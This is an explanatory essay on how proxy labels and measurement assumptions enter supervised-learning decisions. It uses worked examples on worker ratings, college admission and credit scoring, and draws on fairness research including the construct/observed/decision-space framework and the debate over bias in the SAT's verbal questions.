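# Observed, Hypothesis and Decision Spaces in Supervised Learning: How Proxy Data Bring Hidden Assumptions into Automated Decisions

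## The spaces and the places where assumptions enter

Supervised learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program derives a rule from examples that already have answers. Banks use such rules to score loan applicants, and employers use them to sort job applications. The rule takes in a record about a person and produces a number or a verdict. The record usually lacks the quality that the people in charge care about, such as an applicant's competence or a patient's need, so designers use something the record does contain as a proxy. They are then assuming that the proxy tracks the missing quality, often without writing the assumption down or even noticing it.

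### From examples to a decision

Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in *Machine Learning*, introduce supervised learning with a task from particle physics. A detector registers deposits of energy, and physicists want to know whether an electron or a proton left them. The sensor readings are the inputs, X. The target variable, or label, Y is 0 for an electron and 1 for a proton. A training set is a long list of such pairs of X and Y. The physicist chooses a family of functions that turn readings into a number, and a loss, which is a formula for how bad a prediction is. One example is the squared loss, (Y − h(X))², where h is the function being evaluated. Training searches the family for the function with the smallest average loss on the training pairs. Since a function may fit those pairs partly by luck, the physicist then computes the same average on a test set of pairs that were not used in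 training.

The model's output is still a number, such as 0.7. To turn it into a decision, someone has to choose a cut-off c, which training does not determine, and classify everything above it as a proton. A higher cut-off mistakes fewer electrons for protons but misses more real protons.

The labels in this example are correct by construction, because they come from a simulator that produced each deposit as an electron's or a proton's. The physicists worry instead about whether the simulated detector behaves like the real one. No such simulator exists for competent and incompetent employees. Jung (2019), in *Machine Learning*, describes the more usual situation, in which inputs are properties that one can easily measure or compute, labels often take expert labour, and the engineer has some freedom in defining both. Defining the label means choosing which question the system will answer,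 and problems arise when there are no recorded answers to the question one would like to ask.

### Two things called a hypothesis space

Learning theorists call the family of functions the hypothesis space. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, compares its members to archers who each get one trial shot to be picked for a competition. If there are too few archers, none may be good, and if there are too many poor ones, one of them will probably hit the bull's eye by accident and be picked. So the engineer has to restrict the set beforehand. Jung shows how drastic this restriction is with the example of a yes-or-no question about a black-and-white picture of 512 by 512 pixels. There are 2 to the power of 2^262,144 conceivable rules for answering it, and a computer can search only a vanishing fraction of them. A popular choice is the set of linear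 maps, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results. Seldin and Jung both treat the restriction as a design choice that rests on knowledge of the field.

"Hypothesis space" can also refer to beliefs about people, such as a depot manager's belief that good drivers are careful and punctual. By carefulness, the manager means a settled disposition that is there whether or not anybody is checking, and no file records it. In *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) call the unobserved qualities on which a designer would like to base a decision the construct space. Keeping "hypothesis class" for the set of functions and "construct space" for the designer's picture of what matters is useful because problems with each need different remedies. An engineer can enlarge the hypothesis class by buying more computing power, but that won't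 correct a manager's mistaken belief about what makes a good driver.

### Construct, observed and decision space

Friedler and colleagues define three metric spaces, which are sets with a distance between any two members. The construct space contains people as they are in the respects that matter for the task, and its distance, by assumption, correctly captures how alike two people are for that task. The observed space contains records. An observation process g, such as an exam, a survey, or a supervisor filling in a form, turns a person p into a record g(p). The decision space contains the possible outputs, which may be verdicts such as admit and reject, or scores to which someone later applies a cut-off.

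The designer wants a map f from the construct space to the decision space, which would give person p the decision f(p). The learning algorithm has no access to p, so it produces a different map, f̃, from records to decisions. The person actually receives f̃(g(p)), where g is the observation process that produces the record. The designer hopes that f̃(g(p)) is close to f(p) for everybody. Training adjusts only f̃, since f exists only as an intention and the observation process was complete before the data reached the engineer.

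Under g, a recorded feature may be a noisy version of one quality, an unknown mixture of several, or a quantity unrelated to any of them, and some qualities are not reflected in any recorded feature. *On the (Im)possibility of Fairness*, a 2020 set of University of Washington lecture notes, gives the example of an employer who wants dedication, reliability and relevant skill. The employer can find out whether an applicant finished high school, whether past employers remember them as punctual, and whether they stayed in their last job for more than six months. Each answer probably correlates with reliability, but all of them together may not be enough to reconstruct it. An applicant may have left their last job after four months because the firm closed, for example. What a designer can promise about fairness therefore depends on their assumptions, such as that g preserves the relevant differences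 between people or that groups are alike in the construct space.

Friedler and colleagues illustrate the scheme with five pairs of a quality and a record.

| Quality (construct space) | Record (observed space) | What the system predicts (decision space) |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | IQ score | How well a student does in college |
| Success at high school | Grade point average | How well a student does in college |
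| Inclination to commit crimes | Crime in the family's past | Reoffending |
| Aversion to risk | Age | Reoffending |
| Knowledge of the job | Years of experience | An employee's productivity |

The proxies in these pairs differ greatly in how closely they relate to what they stand for. An IQ score comes from a test that psychologists built to measure intelligence, whether or not it succeeds. Years of experience measure how long someone has held a job, but not how well they did it. A family history of crime describes the conduct of relatives rather than the person's own. In the observed space, they are all columns of numbers, and nothing in the data records these differences.

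A further difficulty with the right-hand column is that performance in college and productivity are not decisions, and neither is straightforward to record. A 2021 version of the scheme deals with this by using four spaces. It separates ideal features from recorded features, as before, and also separates ideal outcomes from recorded outcomes. For example, how well a student will do in college is an ideal outcome, while the student's grade average at the end of the first year is a recorded one. In this version, the construct spaces express the best current understanding of a task, which is open to revision, rather than a timeless truth about people. That seems right, and it means that two designers can disagree about the construct space without either having misread the data.

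The added distinction matters because proxies cause different problems as inputs and as outcomes. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) gives an input example: days worked in the past three years, used as a proxy for job stability, understates the stability of women who took maternity leave. If the recorded outcomes are sound, training offers some protection, because it tends to give little weight to inputs that predict them badly. It offers no such protection when the outcome itself is a proxy, because training scores the model's predictions against that outcome. If this label differs systematically from the ideal outcome, which is called "label bias", even a model with perfect inputs will learn to predict the wrong thing.

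### Why competence has no column in the data

Social scientists have dealt with this problem for much longer than computer scientists have. Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, adopt the social scientists' vocabulary. A construct is an abstraction that researchers cannot observe directly and must infer from things they can observe. Researchers operationalize a construct by committing to a measurement model, which states how the construct relates to the data. Even measuring height requires decisions about whether shoes count and whether standing height is the relevant quantity for someone who uses a wheelchair. With a decent ruler, the errors are as often too high as too low, so the average of many measurements approaches the true height. On dating websites, the errors do not cancel because both men and women overstate their height, men more often and by more. Collecting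 more profiles therefore makes the average more precise but does not correct it.

Competence is harder to measure than height because no instrument measures it directly. An employer can count the parcels a driver delivers, set a test, or ask the supervisor, but each result also depends on other things, such as the route or the supervisor's temper. People also disagree about what competence at a job includes, and whether a fast driver who never helps a colleague is better than a slower one who does. Jacobs and Wallach call such constructs contested and ask designers at least to say which understanding they are measuring.

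An employer who regards some supervisor ratings as mistaken is relying on a construct of competence that is separate from the rating. The employer could instead define competence as whatever the supervisor's form records. This definition is consistent and leaves no measurement error, but few employers would accept it, because it makes every rating correct and so they could no longer ask whether a supervisor is unfair.

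One way to find out that a measure is bad is to check its reliability, which Jacobs and Wallach treat mainly as test-retest reliability. If the construct has not changed, measuring it again at another time should give a similar result. Britain's Universal Credit benefits system was unreliable in this sense. It added up a claimant's wages over a rolling month that began with the claim, so a salary of £1,000 paid on 30 March and again on 29 April could count as a monthly income of £2,000, and the claimant lost benefits. Recalculating the figure with the month starting on a different day would have exposed the fault.

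A reliable measure can still have low construct validity, which is the degree to which it captures the intended construct. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven aspects of construct validity. Their running example is income as a measure of socioeconomic status.

- Face validity: the results look plausible. Chief executives do come out above baristas.
- Content validity: the measure covers the whole construct, includes only what belongs to it, and combines the parts in the right way. Income leaves out wealth and education, so a rich artist with small earnings comes out too low.
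- Convergent validity: the results agree with those of other measures that researchers have already validated.
- Discriminant validity: the results do not track some different construct. A measure of status that correlated perfectly with gender would be suspect.
- Predictive validity: the results relate as expected to things outside the measure, such as what people buy.
- Hypothesis validity: the results support what researchers have good reason to believe about the construct, for example that people of lower status tend to have worse health. Wealthy students with low incomes and good health are an exception, and a useful one, because they point to what the measure omits.
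- Consequential validity: people can live with what happens when somebody uses the measure. A kitchen counter built to standing height may be useless to its owner.

Each of these kinds of validity is a matter of degree. Agreement between measures proves little if both have the same fault. Despite its name, predictive validity differs from the test that machine learning engineers run, because it compares the measure with something outside itself, while a test set contains more of the same label.

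### A model with no test error

Suppose two equal-sized groups of workers, A and B, all have a true competence of 6 out of 10. Supervisors rate the workers in group A at 6 and those in group B at 5, perhaps because group B works at a depot where the supervisors mark harshly. The firm trains a model on these ratings, with the depot as one of the inputs, and the model predicts 6 for group A and 5 for group B. The test set consists of other workers rated by the same supervisors, so the test error is zero. The firm promotes everyone whose predicted rating is above 5.5. All of group A passes and all of group B fails, although they are equally competent.

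The average squared error against true competence is 0.5, because it is 0 for half the workers and 1 for the other half. Nobody at the firm can compute this figure, since no column in its data records true competence. Adding workers to the training set or using a larger network would not change the error.

If the firm removes the depot from the inputs, and nothing else in the record reveals it, the model's best prediction is 5.5 for everyone, so everyone receives the same decision. Its test error rises from 0 to 0.25, while its error against true competence falls from 0.5 to 0.25. An engineer who compared the two models by test error would therefore choose the one with the larger error against true competence.

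### What the learner converges to

The example is an instance of something general. Write m(X) = E[Y | X] for the average label among people with inputs X. For any function h,

E[(Y − h(X))²] = E[(Y − m(X))²] + E[(m(X) − h(X))²].

The cross term drops out because Y − m(X) averages to zero at every value of X. Only the last term depends on h, and it is smallest when h equals m. So under squared loss the best predictor is the conditional average of the label, a standard result that Duarte and colleagues also state. A learner gets close to m if its hypothesis class contains a function close to m and there are enough data.

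Now let Y∗ be the ideal outcome, the one the designer would predict if anyone could record it. Since Y = Y∗ + (Y − Y∗), the learner's destination splits into two parts:

m(X) = E[Y∗ | X] + E[Y − Y∗ | X].

The designer wanted E[Y∗ | X]. The remainder, b(X) = E[Y − Y∗ | X], is the average recording error among people with those inputs. At the two depots it is 0 and −1. Against the ideal outcome, the error of the best predictor is

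E[(Y∗ − m(X))²] = E[Var(Y∗ | X)] + E[b(X)²].

More data bring h closer to m but do not change these two terms. The test score does not help with b(X) either, because it measures the distance to Y, so the recording error is another pattern for the model to learn.

The harm b(X) does depends on how it varies with the inputs. Careless mistakes that average out to zero for every kind of person only slow learning. An offset that is the same for everyone leaves the ranking intact, though it can make a cut-off fixed in advance select too many or too few people. The ranking changes only when the offset varies with the inputs. The same is true of yes-or-no labels. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for such labels, leads the learner towards the probability that Y = 1 given X, and b(X) is then the share of people with inputs X who have a false yes on record minus the share who have a false no.

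Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, worked out what this means for the common advice to give a model every available input. The advice is sound if the label equals the true outcome plus an error that is independent of the inputs, because extra inputs then never make the best predictor worse on the true outcome. With systematic error, the advice can fail. If the richer model's predictions do not rise with the true outcome among people who are alike in all the other inputs, the model without the extra input predicts the true outcome at least as well. The depot example meets this condition trivially, since true competence is the same for everyone. In the simplest cases, a designer should leave out an input if, given the other inputs, its correlation with the label and its correlation with the true outcome have opposite signs.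 The designer can estimate the first correlation from the data, but the second involves the unobserved Y∗, so the designer has to argue for its sign from knowledge of how the labels were produced.

Subtracting b(X) runs into the same obstacle. The data contain only the sum of the two parts, and infinitely many pairs have the same sum, so separating them requires an assumption. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) lists several methods for counteracting biased labels, all of which work under simplifying assumptions.

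Knowing who produced the labels can narrow down the possible sources of error. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) treats each human label as the item's true value plus error from the item's difficulty, the rater's consistent tendencies, such as a supervisor's harshness, and random variation at the time of rating. Asking the same supervisor again averages out only the random variation. Having supervisors from several depots rate the same workers would reveal the harshness, unless they all share it. Chew and colleagues found evidence for every component of their model in a dataset where several annotators judged how one sentence relates to another. They also allow for tasks, such as spotting hate speech, where raters may legitimately differ and each has their own true value. In those tasks Y∗ is not a single hidden number, and somebody has to decide whose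 judgement the system should predict before error can be defined.

Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Ground(less) Truth* that building a predictive model takes two steps. In the measurement step, the designer decides what will count as Y∗, and in the prediction step, the algorithm learns to predict that from X. Held-out data can test only the prediction step. Every predictive model includes a measurement step, but designers often leave it implicit. Five of the methods for combining human and machine decisions that the paper reviews assume that Y equals Y∗. The paper recommends several checks, including training on one proxy to see how well the predictions match other outcomes that experts connect with the same construct, and calculating how large the recording error would have to be to overturn a conclusion. It also describes a thought experiment, the Oracle Test, in which one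 imagines a model that predicts the proxy perfectly and asks what concerns remain. The depot model does predict its proxy perfectly, and the remaining concern is that half the workers lose a promotion they deserve.

### Assumptions outside the labels

*A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making* (Dobbe, Dean and colleagues, 2018) identifies four places where technical bias can enter. Technical bias comes from the tools used to turn data into a model, rather than from prejudice already present in society. Labels are one of the four places, and they get most of the attention here because ordinary testing cannot expose bias in them.

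Measurement is one place where assumptions enter. When Netflix replaced its scale of one to five stars with likes, it could no longer distinguish viewers who enjoyed a film from those who adored it, which changed how the system represented its viewers and what it recommended to them. Dobbe and colleagues use "label bias" for cases such as using arrest records in place of crimes. They use "optimization bias" for a problem that arises when engineers tune a model. The engineers have to decide how many wrongly flagged people are worth one missed case, and it is often unclear who is entitled to decide that. Setting the cut-off is a similar choice. If the firm with the two depots had set it at 4.5, everyone would have passed, and the biased ratings would have done no harm in that decision.

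The remaining source of assumptions is modelling, which means choosing features and a hypothesis class. Suppose that a job requires both experience and training, so that workers with both have a competence of 8 and all others have a competence of 4. Suppose also that the four combinations are equally common and the labels are perfect. A firm fits a linear model, which predicts competence as a constant plus one amount for experience and another for training. The best fit under squared loss predicts 3 for workers with neither, 5 for workers with only one, and 7 for workers with both. With a cut-off of 4.5, a worker with only experience passes and a worker with neither fails, though both have a competence of 4. By choosing a linear model, the firm has assumed, without saying so, that experience adds the same amount with or without training. More data will not remove this assumption. In this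 case, at least, the test error is above zero, and trying a richer hypothesis class would reveal the problem. Jacobs and Wallach point to a similar assumption in a widely used model of teacher effectiveness, which treats a pupil's score as a sum of teachers' contributions.

### Six questions

A person can ask six questions to find the assumptions in a particular system. The answers below are for the firm with the two depots.

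1. Which ideal quality is the decision meant to depend on? Competence at the job, in a sense that the firm ought to spell out.
2. Which recorded inputs does the system receive? Each worker's file, including the depot.
3. Which recorded outcome does the model learn to predict? The supervisor's rating. It also matters who has such an outcome at all, because many records exist only for people who received a certain decision.
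4. What link between the records and the ideal quality does the designer assume? That equally competent workers receive equal ratings, whichever depot they work at.
5. What decision follows from the output? Promotion for everyone above 5.5, a figure that somebody chose.
6. What could show the link to be wrong? The firm could send supervisors to rate workers at the other depot, or compare the ratings with a count of completed jobs in which no supervisor has a hand. Further ratings by the same supervisors at the same depots could not show it, however many the firm collected.

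## College admission: potential, test scores and two assumptions about measurement

The firm with the two depots could check its ratings by having supervisors swap depots. A college admissions office has no check that simple, because the quality it wants may not show for years. In Friedler and colleagues' running example, the office wants to admit students on their potential, which it assumes depends on intelligence, diligence and grit, roughly the passion and perseverance to pursue a chosen goal. It has school grades, scores from a standardized test such as the SAT, and perhaps a survey in which applicants rate their own grit.

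The office also has to decide at what point in life it wants to assess these qualities. If it wants people who have already achieved a lot, it should consider their diligence and intelligence at the time of application. If it wants innate potential regardless of upbringing, it should consider the same qualities at birth. If it regards admission as a social equalizer, it should instead consider the qualities applicants would have had if their class backgrounds had been equal. Each choice defines a different construct space, but the applicant's file is the same in all three cases.

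Such an office might answer the six questions as follows.

1. Ideal quality: potential, at a point in life that the office has to specify.
2. Recorded inputs: grades, test scores and survey answers.
3. Recorded outcome: first-year college grades, or whether the student graduates within six years. Only students who enrolled have either.
4. Assumed link: either that the records preserve the real differences between applicants, or that groups of applicants are alike whatever the records show.
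5. Decision: admission for everyone above a cut-off, which usually depends on the number of places.
6. What could show the link to be wrong: later performance, up to a point, since college grades are a proxy too.

### Distortion, group skew and structural bias

Suppose ten people apply, five from group A and five from group B, and a test gives each of them a score between 0 and 1. The scores are 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 in group A and 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 in group B, so the averages differ by 0.2. Suppose for now that the two groups are equally able, with true abilities from 0.5 to 0.9 in both, and that the test lowers every score in group B by 0.2.

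Friedler and colleagues measure the damage with a quantity called distortion. Let d be the distance between two people in the construct space and d̂ the distance between their records. The distortion of the observation process g is the smallest number ρ for which

|d(p, q) − d̂(g(p), g(q))| ≤ ρ

holds for every pair of people p and q. An applicant from group A and an equally able one from group B are 0 apart in ability and 0.2 apart on the test, so the distortion here is at least 0.2, and no other pair fares worse. Distortion is a worst-case measure: one badly recorded pair among thousands of applicants is enough to make it large.

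Checking whether a test treats groups differently requires a measure of the distance between groups. Friedler and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance, W. In *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews*, Yeom and Tschantz (2018) explain it by picturing each group's distribution as a mound of sand. W is the least work needed to reshape one mound into the other, where work is the amount of sand moved times the distance it travels. Every score in group B must shift by 0.2 to match group A's scores, so W is 0.2 in the observed space, while in the construct space it is 0.

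The next step compares the two spaces with each other. The Gromov-Wasserstein distance, GW, looks for the matching under which the distances in one space agree best with those in the other, and equals half the average disagreement that remains. Friedler and colleagues apply it twice:

- ρ_b, the between-groups distance, treats each group as a single point, computes GW between the two arrangements of groups, and divides by the number of pairs of groups.
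- ρ_w, the within-group distance, computes GW for each group separately and takes the average.

Group skew is the ratio σ = ρ_b / ρ_w. It is a ratio so that an exam that stretches or squeezes everyone's scores alike does not count as biased. Structural bias is group skew above some threshold t between the construct space and the observed space. Direct discrimination is group skew above t between the observed space and the decision space. A procedure is non-discriminatory if the group skew between the construct space and the decision space is at most t.

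The ten applicants expose a weakness in this definition. The groups coincide in the construct space and lie 0.2 apart in the observed space. Two people drawn at random come from different groups half the time, so the average disagreement is 0.1 and ρ_b is half of that, 0.05. But ρ_w is 0, because the test preserves every distance inside each group, so the ratio is undefined. Friedler and colleagues consider this case unlikely, although it arises when a test takes the same amount off everyone in a group, which is about the simplest kind of bias a test can have. They deal with it by shifting every point randomly by up to a small amount δ, which adds something of the order of δ to both the numerator and the denominator. If it adds exactly δ to each, the skew is (0.05 + δ)/δ, which is 6 for δ = 0.01 and 1.5 for δ = 0.1. With a threshold of 2, the same test on the same applicants is therefore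 structurally biased for δ = 0.01 but not for δ = 0.1.

### The two assumptions

The admissions office has no record of applicants' true abilities, so it has to assume something about those abilities or about the test. Friedler and colleagues describe two possible assumptions.

"What you see is what you get" is the assumption that the distortion between the construct space and the observed space is at most a small ε, such as 0.01. In college admission, it means that the office can compare applicants' abilities correctly using some combination of grades and test scores. Friedler and colleagues also include random error in this assumption, as long as it affects all groups alike, because engineers have standard methods for learning from noisy data.

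"We're all equal" is the assumption that the Wasserstein distance between any two groups in the construct space is below some small ε. Individuals may still differ by any amount. Friedler and colleagues allow a second reading, in which the groups differ but the office should treat them as if they were equal, because the differences come from things outside the applicants' control, such as the neighbourhood school. They use one axiom for both readings because the mathematics is the same.

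Both assumptions can hold at once, although their names suggest two answers to one question. The first concerns the relation between people and their records, while the second concerns only people. If both held, the groups' records would be nearly alike, so a gap of 0.2 means that at least one assumption is false. The gap alone is not enough to tell which one, and both may be false.

### What follows from each assumption

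Friedler and colleagues call a procedure fair to individuals if people who are close in the construct space receive similar decisions. That is, whenever the distance d(p, q) between two people in that space is at most ε, their decisions differ by at most ε′.

Their first result (Theorem 4.1) is that an office can achieve this if what it sees is what it gets. Suppose the records distort distances between people by at most r, and the decision rule distorts distances between records by at most s. Two people who are ε apart then have records at most ε + r apart and receive decisions at most ε + r + s apart. With ε = 0.05, r = 0.01 and s = 0.02, the decisions differ by no more than 0.08. The proof only adds these terms, and the result depends on the assumption that r is small. If r is 0.2, as it is for the ten applicants when the groups are equally able, the guarantee is nearly useless.

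A yes-or-no decision breaks the guarantee that similar applicants receive similar decisions, even when the records are excellent (Theorem 4.2). The argument treats admission and rejection as 1 apart and applies to any rule that admits some applicants and rejects others. If a circle around one applicant's record expands until it includes both admitted and rejected applicants, two almost identical records near its edge will have opposite decisions. If the records are faithful, the two people are almost identical as well.

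The proof assumes that there are no large gaps between applicants' scores. The ten applicants don't meet this assumption, because the closest two on opposite sides of a 0.65 cut-off score 0.6 and 0.7, a gap of 0.1. So the theorem matters for a college with tens of thousands of applicants, where somebody will always have just missed the cut-off, but it has little relevance to small or clearly divided pools.

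The office can also avoid the problem by changing the decision space. It could hold a lottery in which the chance of admission rises steadily from 0 at a score of 0.55 to 1 at a score of 0.75. Applicants with scores of 0.649 and 0.651 would then have chances of 49.5 and 50.5 per cent, though one might still get in and the other not. Reporting a predicted score instead of a verdict also avoids the problem, but it returns once someone applies a cut-off to that score.

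The third result (Theorem 4.3) concerns groups. Suppose that all groups are equal to within ε, and that the office uses a rule under which the groups' decisions are equal to within ε′. The between-groups distance is then at most the larger of ε and ε′, while the within-group distance is at least δ because of the random shifts. The skew from people to decisions is therefore at most max(ε, ε′)/δ. This bound holds however badly the test treats one of the groups, since neither the assumption nor the rule depends on the test being accurate.

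The bound's usefulness depends on δ, which the analyst chose to avoid dividing by zero. With ε and ε′ both at 0.02, the bound is 0.2 if δ is 0.1 and 20 if δ is 0.001. The phrase "guarantees non-discrimination" is therefore too strong for this result.

Equal admission rates also don't show whether the right members of each group get in. Yeom and Tschantz describe a rule that gives a favourable decision to the deserving half of one group and the undeserving half of the other. The rates are equal, but every decision in the second group is wrong. Group skew doesn't detect the mistake either, because GW uses the best-fitting matching between people and decisions and does not follow each person through the process.

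### A gap of 0.2 and two opposite rules

Suppose now that the college has four places for the ten applicants, and that nobody knows whether the test treats group B correctly. The average scores satisfy

observed gap = true gap + measurement gap.

As with the depot ratings, the data show only the sum, here 0.2, and the office's decision depends on how that sum is split. The table shows the four most able applicants under each of four ways of splitting the 0.2 gap, with group A's scores taken as accurate.

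| True gap | Measurement gap | The four most able, by their recorded scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | A: 0.9, 0.8, 0.7; B: 0.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | A: 0.9, 0.8; B: 0.7; a tie between A's 0.7 and B's 0.6 |
| 0 | 0.2 | A: 0.9, 0.8; B: 0.7, 0.6 |
| 0.3 | −0.1 | A: 0.9, 0.8, 0.7; a tie between A's 0.6 and B's 0.7 |

An office that believes its records uses a single cut-off of 0.65 and admits three people from group A and one from group B. An office that believes the groups are equal uses cut-offs of 0.75 for group A and 0.55 for group B, and admits two from each. The two offices disagree about one place, which goes to either the group A applicant who scored 0.7 or the group B applicant who scored 0.6.

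Each rule is unfair to someone if the other assumption is true. If the test is accurate, the separate cut-offs reject a person with an ability of 0.7 and admit one with 0.6. If the test scores group B 0.2 too low, the single cut-off rejects a person with an ability of 0.8 and admits one with 0.7. Friedler and colleagues conclude more generally that rules that equalize group outcomes are unfair to individuals if the records are accurate, and that rules that treat similar records similarly are discriminatory if the records are structurally biased.

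As the last row shows, a test can hide a difference, for example if it is so easy that the strongest applicants cannot show how much more they know. This case is easy to forget because people who discuss biased tests usually think of tests that exaggerate a difference.

### Positions between the extremes

Most people will suspect that only part of such a gap is real. Yeom and Tschantz formalize this suspicion as a family of assumptions with one parameter. They apply these assumptions to the outcome that a model predicts, such as graduating within six years, used as a proxy for success at university.

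Their parameter α is the share of the recorded disparity that reflects a true one:

true disparity = α × recorded disparity.

If 80 per cent of group A and 60 per cent of group B graduate, the recorded disparity is 0.2. The true disparity is then zero if α = 0 and 0.2 if α = 1. The assumption that what you see is what you get implies α = 1, but the converse does not hold, because the true and recorded disparities can be equal even when the records misjudge many individuals. A model passes the corresponding test if its rates of favourable predictions for the two groups differ by no more than α times the recorded disparity. With α = 0.5 the limit is 0.1, so a model may predict success for 70 per cent of one group and 60 per cent of the other.

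Yeom and Tschantz also work out what a wrong guess costs. If the office uses a value α′ that is too low, the model's accuracy on true success, averaged over the two groups, can be at most

1 − ½(α − α′) × recorded disparity.

If the true α is 0.5 and the guess is 0, a model required to have equal rates can be at most 95% accurate, five percentage points below a perfect model. If the guess is too high, a model can pass the equal-rates test and still enlarge the true disparity between the groups. The two mistakes therefore affect different people, and an office unsure about α has to decide which one it would rather risk.

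Their framework is more realistic than either extreme, but it doesn't give the value of α, which can't be determined from the data either. It also leaves out the last row of the table, since α cannot exceed 1. Yeom and Tschantz present their tests as a diagnostic. They recommend investigating a model that fails one rather than simply adjusting it until it passes.

They also show that a cut-off can do harm that is not apparent from the predictions. Suppose that half of each group will succeed. A model gives everyone in group A a chance of 0.50. In group B it gives 98 per cent a chance of 0.51, and the remaining 2 per cent, all of whom will fail, a chance of 0. These predictions are correct in the sense that 51 per cent of the people given a chance of 0.51 succeed. But an office that sets its cut-off at 0.505 will admit nearly all of group B and nobody from group A. Colleges have a fixed number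 of places, so they cannot avoid using a cut-off.

### Equal treatment without a measurement error

So far, the case for treating groups equally has rested on a claim about the test, but it can be made without one. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, argue that Friedler and colleagues merged two spaces that should be separate. One contains people's innate potential, and the other contains the abilities they have developed by the time they are measured. They use the term "life's bias" for the influences that come between the two, including people's schools, their parents' income and connections, and the stereotypes they grew up with. In their example, applicants from a poorer group really are less qualified when they apply, because they more often have to take odd jobs while others do unpaid internships.

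The observed gap then combines a gap in potential, a gap due to life's bias and a measurement gap. If the whole 0.2 comes from life's bias, then the test is accurate and group B is less prepared, but the groups are equal in potential. Whether an admissions office should then use one cut-off or two would be a moral question even if the test were perfect.

Hertweck and colleagues consider a rule that requires equal selection rates if and only if the groups have equal potential and the observed gap comes from measurement bias or unjust life's bias. The reasoning is that people are not responsible for errors in records or for the circumstances of their birth, so neither should keep them from getting a place.

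Theories of justice disagree about which influences count as "unjust". *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) describes luck egalitarianism as accepting inequalities only if they do not result from brute luck. John Rawls's theory accepts inequalities that reflect talent and motivation, provided that social class at birth does not influence them and that society's institutions do as much as possible for the worst-off. Some philosophers see nothing unjust in parents reading bedtime stories to their children, even if this raises the children's test scores and is more common in some cultures than in others.

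Hertweck and colleagues then reject their own rule as a general one because of two counterexamples. Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022) give a similar case in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* Two groups have the same innate risk of a deadly disease, but one has poor access to good food and therefore falls ill more often. A model decides who receives a preventive treatment with severe side effects. Because the groups have equal potential and the cause of the gap is unjust, the rule requires equal rates of treatment, which would deny treatment to people in the disadvantaged group who need it. Weerts and colleagues explain that the rule depends only on the cause of a gap, without accounting for how the decision affects the person who receives it. They add a further space, the utility space, to represent these effects.

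College admission probably falls between two examples, a job interview and a loan. Every candidate gains from being selected for an interview, so equal potential supports equal selection rates. With a loan, those who can repay gain and those who default end up worse off. Nearly everyone benefits from a place at a college that supports weaker students, but a student who drops out in debt may have been better off elsewhere. The argument for equal rates is therefore stronger at a college that helps its students catch up.

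### Mapping equal aptitude across groups

More recently, Sonna and Grastien (2025) proposed a way to compare individuals directly. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* starts from aptitude, a quality that matters for the task and does not depend on group membership. The same aptitude may produce different recorded features in different groups, so Sonna and Grastien assume a function for each group that maps aptitude to features. An auditor can invert one group's function to get from a record to the aptitude behind it, then apply the other group's function to find the counterpart record in that group. A decision is fair if the counterpart receives the same decision.

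Sonna and Grastien's example uses a simplified version of a German dataset on credit applicants and a small neural network that sorts them into good and bad risks. The network rates Yahya, a man, as a good risk. A sufficient explanation for this rating includes his age, his savings, the length of his last loan, that he wants to buy a car and that he is single, but not his gender. No woman in the data is both single and borrowing for a car, so the explanation covers only men, and Sonna and Grastien classify the decision as biased by proxy. They construct a female counterpart with the same age, savings and loan length who is not single. The network rates her as a good risk too, so they conclude that Yahya's decision is fair. They remark that a fair procedure may sometimes have to use group membership or a proxy for it, which also applies to the office with two cut-offs.

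The method needs the translation to be known and invertible. Sonna and Grastien assume, for simplicity, that it is a bijection, which means that every aptitude can occur in every group and that different aptitudes always leave different records. A test with a top score violates this assumption, because two applicants of different ability can both reach the top. The harder problem is knowing which translation is correct. For the ten applicants, one possible translation maps a score of 0.7 in group A to 0.7 in group B, and another maps it to 0.5. Both are bijections, but the first amounts to "what you see is what you get" and the second to "we're all equal", so the auditor has to choose between these assumptions before using the method. In the credit example, the choice came from the decision to hold age, savings and loan length fixed and let the other features vary. The proposal does make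 an office write its translation down, where others can dispute it.

### The quarrel over the SAT's verbal questions

Friedler and colleagues mention research on the SAT's verbal questions, which has a contentious history, as a reason to suspect structural bias. In 2003 Roy Freedle of the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which develops the SAT, published an article claiming that the test was biased against Black students. Santelices and Wilson (2010), in *Unfair Treatment?*, checked the claim with newer tests and upheld it for the verbal section.

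Both studies looked for differential item functioning by checking whether Black and white students with the same total score did equally well on particular questions. According to Inside Higher Ed, both found that some easier verbal questions favoured white students and some of the hardest favoured Black students, and neither found this pattern in mathematics. Santelices and Wilson found no such effect for Latino students. Freedle's explanation for the verbal pattern was that easy questions use everyday words, whose meaning depends on the culture one grows up in, while hard questions use rare words, which people learn at school or from books.

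Dorans (2010), in *Unfair Treatment vs. Confirmation Bias?*, criticised both studies. Dorans worked at ETS and had a stake in the matter, but several of the points are easy to check. Freedle had left unanswered questions out of the averages, which inflated the effect. Santelices and Wilson used only Californian students, about 3,300 white and 700 Black for the 1994 tests and 6,600 white and 900 Black for the 1999 tests. Two of the correlations they reported between a question's difficulty and its tendency to favour one group, −0.41 and −0.14, came from the same set of questions with the sections in a different order. Dorans repeated the 1999 analysis with national data on 227,931 white and 28,753 Black students and found a correlation of −0.18. For the 1994 edition it was −0.02. No question in the 1999 edition put Black students more than nine percentage points behind white students with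 the same total score, and the typical difference was about three points in either direction.

Dorans did not deny that the pattern exists. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning*, a report from the maker of the rival ACT test, notes that other researchers have replicated it with different statistical methods. The pattern is most plausibly real but small.

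Analysis of differential item functioning also has little bearing on the split of the observed gap. Because the method compares students with the same total score, differences on single questions average out to about zero over the whole test. If every question understated Black students' ability by the same amount, the total would understate it too, and the method would find no differential item functioning, however large the measurement gap.

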